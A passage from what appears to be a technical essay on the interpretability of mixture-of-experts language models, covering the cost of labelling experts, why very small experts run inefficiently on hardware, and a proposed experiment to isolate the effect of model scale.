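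This is mildly reassuring, but neighbouring checkpoints may be closer together in later training, and a neuron can keep its rank while responding to something different. It is also unclear whether the result extends to reasoning training like DeepSeek-R1's. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) explains that DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share an architecture with 671 billion parameters. Researchers could therefore label the same experts in both models and count how many labels changed.

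### The cost of labels

Kimi K3 has 82,432 routed experts in total, less than a third of the 262,144 in a single layer of Monet. Each Monet expert is a pair of parts, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model has 6.3 million pairs across its 24 layers. Four layers share each router, so labelling the pairs by routing weights alone would require 1.6 million labels. The pairs are made from only 24,576 separate parts, about as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro has experts. Labelling the parts would take much less work, if they turned out to have clear meanings.

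Herbst and colleagues labelled nearly 1,100 experts with a language model. Kimi K3 has 75 times as many. Labelling them all would be a large but reasonable job, largely because short labels omit so much of what each expert contains. Describing those contents would take far more work. With up to 2,000 latents per expert, the approach of Zhuo and colleagues would require as many as 165 million descriptions for Kimi K3, plus an autoencoder for every layer. Describing hidden neurons instead would require 253 million descriptions.

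### Why tiny experts are hard to run

Far smaller experts would each hold fewer features, but modern hardware runs them inefficiently. Loading weights from memory is slow, so a device needs to use each loaded weight on many tokens. In a batch of 8,192 tokens, an evenly used Kimi K3 expert processes about 146. A PEER layer that selects 128 of 1,048,576 experts would give each expert one token on average, so the device would use each loaded weight on very few tokens.

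The number of separate lookups is also a problem. Kimi K3's 16 selected experts together have 528 million weights per layer. Single-neuron experts of the kind used in PEER would have 14,336 weights each at the same residual-stream width, so each layer would have to select 36,864 of them per token to match that capacity.

Large mixtures also depend on expert parallelism, in which each device stores some of the experts and receives the tokens routed to them. With 32 devices, each holds 28 of the 896 routed experts in a Kimi K3 layer. If the 16 selected experts were spread at random, each token would go to about 13 devices. With 128 selected experts, as in PEER, it would nearly always go to at least 31, and the devices would spend more time exchanging vectors.

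Monet's pairs can't be distributed this way without copying their shared parts. Park and colleagues consider expert parallelism impractical for so many composed experts, so Monet runs all its parts on every token. A Monet model with 2.8 trillion parameters would therefore use about 27 times as many parameters per token as Kimi K3.

MoWE is easier to distribute, but its router requires a lot of computation. Mankash and colleagues gave each of the d output coordinates its own expert, so the router needs d² multiplications. If the active fraction and the eight neurons per expert stay fixed, the computation in the selected experts also grows with d², so the router would continue to use more than half of the layer's computation at any model size. Widening the experts would reduce that share, but it would also give each expert more neurons in which to mix concepts.

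### An experiment that would isolate scale

None of these comparisons changes size alone. To isolate the effect of size, researchers could train one architecture at several sizes, for example with 1, 4, 16 and 64 billion total parameters, and keep the active fraction at 8/128. The models would need the same mix of text, the same router and balancing method, no shared experts and no later training. Training tokens should grow in proportion to parameters, because otherwise the larger models would be less fully trained. Several runs at the smaller sizes would show how much the results vary by chance.

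The scoring also has to stay the same across model sizes. Researchers should sample the same number of units at random from every model, use passages from the whole range of each unit's activity, and keep the same explainer and judge. Picking the best unit would favour larger models, which have more candidates. Scoring a dense model at each size would show whether scores change simply because larger models represent subtler concepts.

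One series of models should keep 128 experts per layer and make them wider. A second should keep expert width fixed and add experts while selecting the same fraction of them, first 16 of 256 and then 32 of 512. If interpretability scores fell only in the first series, the likely cause would be too many features per expert, and adding experts could offset it. If scores fell in both, adding experts at the same active fraction would not be enough to prevent the decline.

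A first test that needs fewer resources could use Monet, whose three published sizes have the same number of experts per layer and were trained on the same number of tokens. Repeating the deletion tests on the smallest and largest would show whether selectivity changes over a fivefold increase in parameters.
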